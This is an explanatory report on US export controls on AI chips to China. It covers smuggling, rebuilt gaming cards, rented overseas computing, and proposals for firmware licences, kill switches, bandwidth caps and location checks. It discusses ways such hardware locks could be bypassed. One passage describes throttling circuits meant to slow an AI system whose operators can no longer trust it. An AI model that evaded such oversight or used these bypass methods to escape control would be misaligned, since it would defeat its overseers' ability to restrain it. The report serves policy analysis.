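Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to Chinese customers then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast.

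Beijing's restrictions are a likely cause. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. The storage figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At a rough market price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 chips, so most of the stored chips cannot have been part of that quarter's revenue.

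### Rebuilt cards

Chinese buyers who wanted more than the reduced chips offered had options besides unlocking them, such as rebuilding a gaming card with more memory. The standard RTX 4090 has 24 GB, while the professional RTX 6000 Ada has 48 GB and uses the same die design. Workshops in China move the GPU from an RTX 4090 to a new circuit board with room for twice as many memory chips. By 2024 AutoDL, the Chinese rental service, was listing RTX 4090 Ds with 48 GB.

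The extra memory lets a rebuilt RTX 4090 hold larger models. At four bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, which is too much for a standard card but leaves some working space on a rebuilt one. The rebuilt card is no faster at arithmetic, and its memory bandwidth stays at about 1,000 GB a second because the GPU has the same number of memory connections.

Workshops that rebuilt the RTX 4090 D with more memory defeated one of Nvidia's commercial limits, not an export limit. The rebuilt card still has only 114 active processors. It needs signed firmware that recognises the larger memory, and public accounts do not establish where the workshops got theirs. They may have used a genuine Nvidia file written for a different board, which would still pass the signature check.

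There seems to be no reliable count of rebuilt cards, but they are common enough for rental companies to offer them. Soldering can therefore unlock capability on a commercial scale when labour is cheap and the work adds enough value to each card.

### Smuggled chips

Buyers who get unrestricted chips through smugglers have no export limit to remove. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records, so the researchers had to rely on court cases, press reports and sellers' claims.

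The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China over three months. It put the price of a server with eight B200s at roughly $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, a rate of about 65,000 a year, which is within the CNAS range. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

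Smuggled chips may have added about as much training capacity as the legal trade did. Analysts expected Nvidia to deliver around a million H20s in 2024. Each had 15% of an H100's computing power, so together they would equal about 150,000 H100s, close to the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips. The comparison is rough, because some smuggled chips were less powerful than an H100 and the H20s were much better at inference than at training. Still, it suggests why a Chinese company might prefer to pay a smuggler rather than employ engineers who might fail to break the H20's limit.

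The 2023 rule was meant to make smuggling harder. It required licences for exports to more countries, to reduce diversion through them, although the Bureau expected to approve most applications for places outside the arms-embargo list. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China.

### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use unrestricted chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres in other countries, and asked cloud providers how it should regulate this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on about 300 rented servers. If each server had eight chips, the engineers would have used about 2,400, more than the 2,048 H800s that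 DeepSeek used to train V3.

On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that this could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. The forecast loss is several times the $9.6 billion a year that Nvidia's licensed sales to China would have brought in at their October rate. It is only an indirect measure of Chinese use, since a data centre with some Chinese customers may serve many others. Kress expected no effect on Nvidia's total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

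## Proposals to restrict AI chips by firmware and licence

Making slower chips for export does not stop a Chinese company from buying a smuggled full-speed chip or renting one in Malaysia. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that run at full speed only while their owner has permission, so that a smuggled chip would soon stop or slow drastically. No AI chip on the market seems to work this way. The most detailed proposal, offline licensing, would use security features that Nvidia's H100 apparently already has.

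### Offline licensing, step by step

Under Petrie's 2024 design, a regulator issues licences for individual chips. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is in the chip's firmware, so an owner who replaced the key would alter the firmware, and secure boot would then keep the chip from starting.

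Once it has started, the chip follows these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks the regulator's signature.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own identity number, and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
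5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

The signature stops owners from writing their own licences. The identity number stops them from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the record of used licences stops them from reusing a licence on the same chip. The chip never has to contact the regulator, so an owner whose chips are cut off from the internet could email a list of identity numbers and load the licences by hand.

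Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been running. The chip does not need to detect what kind of work it is doing, so he thinks the design is probably simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter. NBMiner's method of getting round that limiter would not work here, because a program cannot avoid using clock cycles by rearranging its work. But a licence cannot allow weather forecasting and forbid AI training on the same chip, so the regulator has to decide which owners to trust.

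### How long a licence would last

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed for an AI chip, it would last about 6.8 days of continuous running. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so a chip that restarted every day would need a new licence every day.

The record of used licences is harder to build than the meter. If the chip kept it in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory, use a licence, restore the copy and use the licence again. Signing the record would not help, because the old copy would also have a valid signature. Fuses solve this problem because burning one is irreversible, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in its fuse memory. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last 681 days and 30 bits would last less than seven months.

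A regulator could issue fewer, larger licences. If each licence allowed 10¹⁶ cycles, 100 bits would last almost 19 years, but a chip could run for up to 68 days after the regulator stopped renewing its licence. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took a little under two months, so one such licence per chip would have covered the whole run.

Petrie also describes a version that needs no fuses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply to that request. Old replies cannot be reused because the random number changes each time. But every restart needs a new reply, so a fault in the regulator's servers could leave a data centre unable to restart its machines.

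Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator later refuses to issue more. To prevent this, the regulator could demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences. The chip can supply that proof through attestation, signing a report on its state with a private key that its owner cannot read.

### Stolen keys and chips already sold

Offline licensing depends on two private keys, the regulator's and the chipmaker's. Anyone with the regulator's key could write unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. That would not protect the chipmaker's key, which could be used to sign firmware with no licence check. Lapsus$ apparently failed to get that kind of key from Nvidia in 2022.

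A chipmaker could also repeat Nvidia's mistake with driver 470.05 by releasing test firmware that lacks the licence check. It could reduce this risk by making test firmware run only on chips with particular identity numbers.

Someone with physical access might tamper with the wires that feed the meter, or disable the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie suggests using several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. He leaves the details of the halt to the chipmaker because they depend on designs that are not public.

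Petrie roughly estimates that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. New chips could leave the factory with the licence check installed. For chips already sold, he suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives might persuade a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips, but not a smuggler's customer, who has no warranty and no prospect of approval. Nvidia had the same problem when it tried to restore the mining limiter with driver 512.95.

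### Operating licences and off-switches

In 2024, CNAS proposed a more ambitious design, in which a hardened security module in every high-end data-centre chip would block the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. Owners could then no longer keep old firmware with a known flaw, which rollback protection alone does not prevent. If the module were separate from the rest of the firmware, a flaw elsewhere would not necessarily disable it.

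*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a later version of Petrie's design that is built into the die. Thousands of small security blocks are scattered across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. When a block's allowance runs out, the block stops its circuit and causes errors in the chip's calculations. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. The blocks would also share one design, so they would all have the same logical flaws.

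A lock could slow a chip instead of stopping it. According to Ansari, a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describes chips that fall to 1% of their performance when a licence expires. An H100 would drop from 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second to about 10 trillion, enough to test a program but not to train a large model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar scheme already on sale, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of processors they own. The scheme shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware this way, but its customers are businesses that buy openly from Intel.

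### Limits on connecting chips

Kulp and colleagues also proposed restricting how many chips can work together. In their "fixed set" design, a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance, and much more slowly with all others. Ansari cites a suggested limit of less than 1 GB a second outside the group, which comes from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. By comparison, the network cards in DeepSeek's cluster could carry 50 GB a second for each GPU.

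Allowing chips to connect only within a fixed, authorised group would let a university run eight chips at full speed while making it hard for a smuggler's customer to combine thousands. It would also complicate repairs, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement would not belong to the group. O'Gara and colleagues discuss an alternative with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips. A regulator could raise the cap after sale, but an attacker might find a way to send the chip the same instruction.

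Another weakness of both designs is that an attacker would not need to unlock every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips could pass combined gradients from one group to the next. Data could also travel over PCIe and through each computer's main processor, an approach similar to FlexLink's on the H800.

Training methods that need less communication are a bigger threat to a bandwidth cap. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines in different places that exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. It has 10 billion parameters, which take up 20 GB at two bytes each. Sending them through a single 1 GB/s connection would take 20 seconds, less than 1% of the interval. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 22 minutes, though several chips could split the transfer. It is unclear whether such methods can produce models as good as the best ones,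 but DeepSeek's work on the H800 suggests that engineers will adapt to a bandwidth cap if they have to.

### Dynamic throttling

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that would slow a chip by degrees while it is running. They are mainly concerned with an AI system that its operators can no longer trust, though they also consider a hostile human user. Their design aims to slow AI work and leave other programs on the chip mostly alone, whereas shutting down the whole chip would stop those programs too.

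The circuits would restrict the chip's memory system in four ways. Three affect the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's processors share, by reducing its size, its bandwidth or its speed of response. The fourth limits how often each processor can use its own local memory. In simulations of an A100, cutting the usable cache to an eighth slowed prompt processing by up to 80% but hardly affected text generation. Making the cache respond more slowly mainly slowed text generation instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

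These results come from simulations of a chip, and nobody has yet built the circuits in silicon. Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker cannot alter the hardware, so their work does not test whether a determined owner could remove the limit. An owner might also get around the limit without removing it, by rewriting an AI program to rely less on the throttled memory, much as DeepSeek arranged its training around slow links.

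### How ready the designs are

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related ways to govern AI computing and sorted them into four levels of readiness. The ratings below are for the ones closest to the proposals in this section.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections and export controls | Currently deployable |
| Location checks through software | Near-term |
| Licence checks built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
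| Licence checks that can resist a well-resourced attacker | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches built into the die | Requires research and development |
| Remote disabling | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Limits on links between chips, built into the chip | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published literature rather than tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings are compatible with Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, because Petrie admits that his version would not be fully secure.

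The stronger versions would take much longer. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to change that.

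### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill in Congress closest to these proposals, is much more modest. It is meant to reveal where exported chips are, and would not require any chip to stop working. Chipmakers would have to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

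The Chip Security Act has become more flexible since Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025. The version the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a replacement text 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this text does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off. The replacement also accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules to protect US competitiveness.

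Besides on-site audits, a company could use ping-based verification, in which a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The total would be at most $12.5 million a year, the price of a few hundred AI chips.

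The check works only if the chip's private key stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who extracted the key could load it onto another device in a permitted country, and that device would then answer in the chip's place. The key should be much harder to copy than the identification number that vgpu_unlock faked, because any program can read that number.

Bill Foster, the Democratic co-sponsor who says Nvidia privately told him it could meet the requirements, added that the company never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre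 GPUs. That makes it hard to argue that chips can't be located when customers cooperate, though it is little evidence of whether they could be located when customers want to hide them.

The bill was still pending on 3 December 2026. Support had grown in November amid scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US investigation for alleged chip smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act, while other reports described it as only under consideration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were circulating revised wording. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group put the chance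 of at least a couple of the proposed chip measures passing at up to 65%.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia called for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Transformer reports that the company considered such features a bad idea for GPUs and feared losing overseas customers' trust.

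The security argument behind this objection is serious, because a mechanism that lets a government stop thousands of chips gives a criminal or a hostile state a valuable target, particularly if hospitals and banks depend on those chips. The commercial worry is also reasonable. A foreign buyer may not want equipment that the US government can turn off, as the Chinese government's suspicions about the H20 showed. Ansari regards sovereignty as the main obstacle to remote disabling, ahead of any technical difficulty.

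Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for it, quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause only limits what the law requires, so a chipmaker could still add a switch voluntarily, although the group describes the clause as a ban. It does answer Nvidia's objection to the bill itself, and a location check does not need to control the chip's calculations.

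The objection is stronger against offline licensing. CNAS argues that operating licences do not need secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and in Petrie's design nobody can order a chip to stop. A hacker who broke into the regulator's systems could prevent it from issuing new licences, but chips with several stored licences would keep running for weeks while the regulator recovered. But for an owner whose government is in a dispute with the United States, losing the use of a chip because nobody renews its licence is little better than having it shut down remotely.

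Sharing control among countries would only partly reassure a chip owner who fears a shutdown. If two out of three regulators must sign each licence, no single government can shut the chips down, but any two can by refusing to sign. If all three must sign, any one can. Requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge, but it also reduces the number of governments needed to block one.

Nvidia's own products weaken its case somewhat. For years, its vGPU driver has stopped computing work on virtual machines that go too long without a licence. But customers accept this when they buy the software, and they can run the licence server themselves, which would defeat the purpose of an export control.

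### The case that the locks would fail

Rohlf (2024) considers these proposals very similar in concept to digital rights management (DRM), the locks that media companies put on films, music and games. DRM has often failed because the customer has both the locked product and the device that unlocks it, and can study them at leisure. A DVD player, for example, has to contain a key that unscrambles films, and programmers worked out how to unscramble DVDs within a few years of the first players.

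GPU limits are an imperfect precedent for AI chip licences. A chip needs only the regulator's public key to check a licence, so taking the chip apart would not reveal how to write new licences. An attacker would have to make the chip skip the check or miscount its cycles. Hobbyists made Nvidia's vGPU driver skip its licence check, but signed firmware would be harder to alter than that driver.

Rohlf expects states to invest far more in breaking these locks than anyone has invested in unlocking iPhones. He assumes they would extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code and break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it. If Lapsus$ could take source code from Nvidia, an intelligence agency could probably do at least as well. None of the commercial limits is known to have faced a state attacker.

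A single flaw could also unlock every chip that shares it. Rohlf contrasts a firmware error, which an attacker could easily exploit on any number of chips, with a design that forces the attacker to extract a different secret from each one. Driver 470.05, a single signed file that anyone could copy, is the clearest precedent. Intel's SGX, which seals off part of a processor from the rest of the computer, had a stronger design, but Ansari lists a series of attacks that broke it.

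The locks would also have to cover every chip powerful enough to matter. Rohlf points out that an adversary will otherwise use whichever chips lack them. Chinese companies already have H800s, smuggled H100s and RTX 4090s rebuilt with extra memory, and a new law cannot add locks to those chips.

### The case that they would hold

Most of the recorded bypasses exploited software on the owner's computer. vgpu_unlock fed false information to a driver, Tiny Corp modified one, and NBMiner changed how a mining program behaved. Limits enforced in the card itself have been harder to bypass. Nvidia's firmware signature checks lasted almost nine years on the GeForce 900 series, and nobody has publicly restored the missing links on an A800 or H800. A lock in signed firmware would be much more like these limits than like a driver check.

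The signature checks had little to protect, though. Nvidia designed the H100's security features to protect cloud customers from one another, and Ansari quotes the RAND report's warning that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Proponents reply that physical attacks are too slow and costly to use on the thousands of chips that a large model needs. Ansari accepts that a state laboratory could probably edit the circuits of one chip, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. This argument seems right for attacks that require a specialised laboratory. It is less certain for attacks a skilled technician could carry out at a workbench, because AI chips are so expensive that the labour might be worth paying for.

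Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and a workshop charges $5,000 to disable its lock. Unlocking 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used, would cost about $10 million, on top of $61 million for the chips. If the work ruined one chip in ten, the extra cost would be about $8,900 for each working chip, which a buyer with no better source might well pay. If it ruined half of them, the extra cost would rise to $40,000, more than the price of another chip. Reliability therefore matters as much as the price of the work. Workshops that rebuild RTX 4090s have shown that delicate soldering can be profitable even on much cheaper cards.

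Inspections could make up for weaker locks. CNAS suggests starting with chips designed to show permanent traces of any tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. The regulator could then refuse new licences to an owner with damaged or missing chips. The vGPU record supports this approach for established companies, which seem to comply largely because they fear audits and losing support. The approach would suit a data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. American inspectors cannot reach chips smuggled into China, so the locks on those chips would have to work without inspections.

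Even a lock that eventually fails could be useful, because AI chips lose value as faster ones replace them. If a chip is worth using for four years, a lock that lasts for the first two restricts it while it is most competitive. The mining limiter partly supports this, since most cards regained full speed only four months before Ethereum mining ended. But miners had partial workarounds long before that, and demand for AI chips has no comparable end date.

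A government would also need to know when the delay was over, but a company training models on smuggled chips would keep its method secret. Petrie and CNAS both propose paying researchers who find flaws and report them privately. The reward could not match what a determined buyer would pay, since a flaw that unlocked 10,000 chips at $30,000 each could be worth up to $300 million. It would have to attract people who would rather report a flaw than sell it, like many of the hobbyists who published their work on Nvidia's cards for free.
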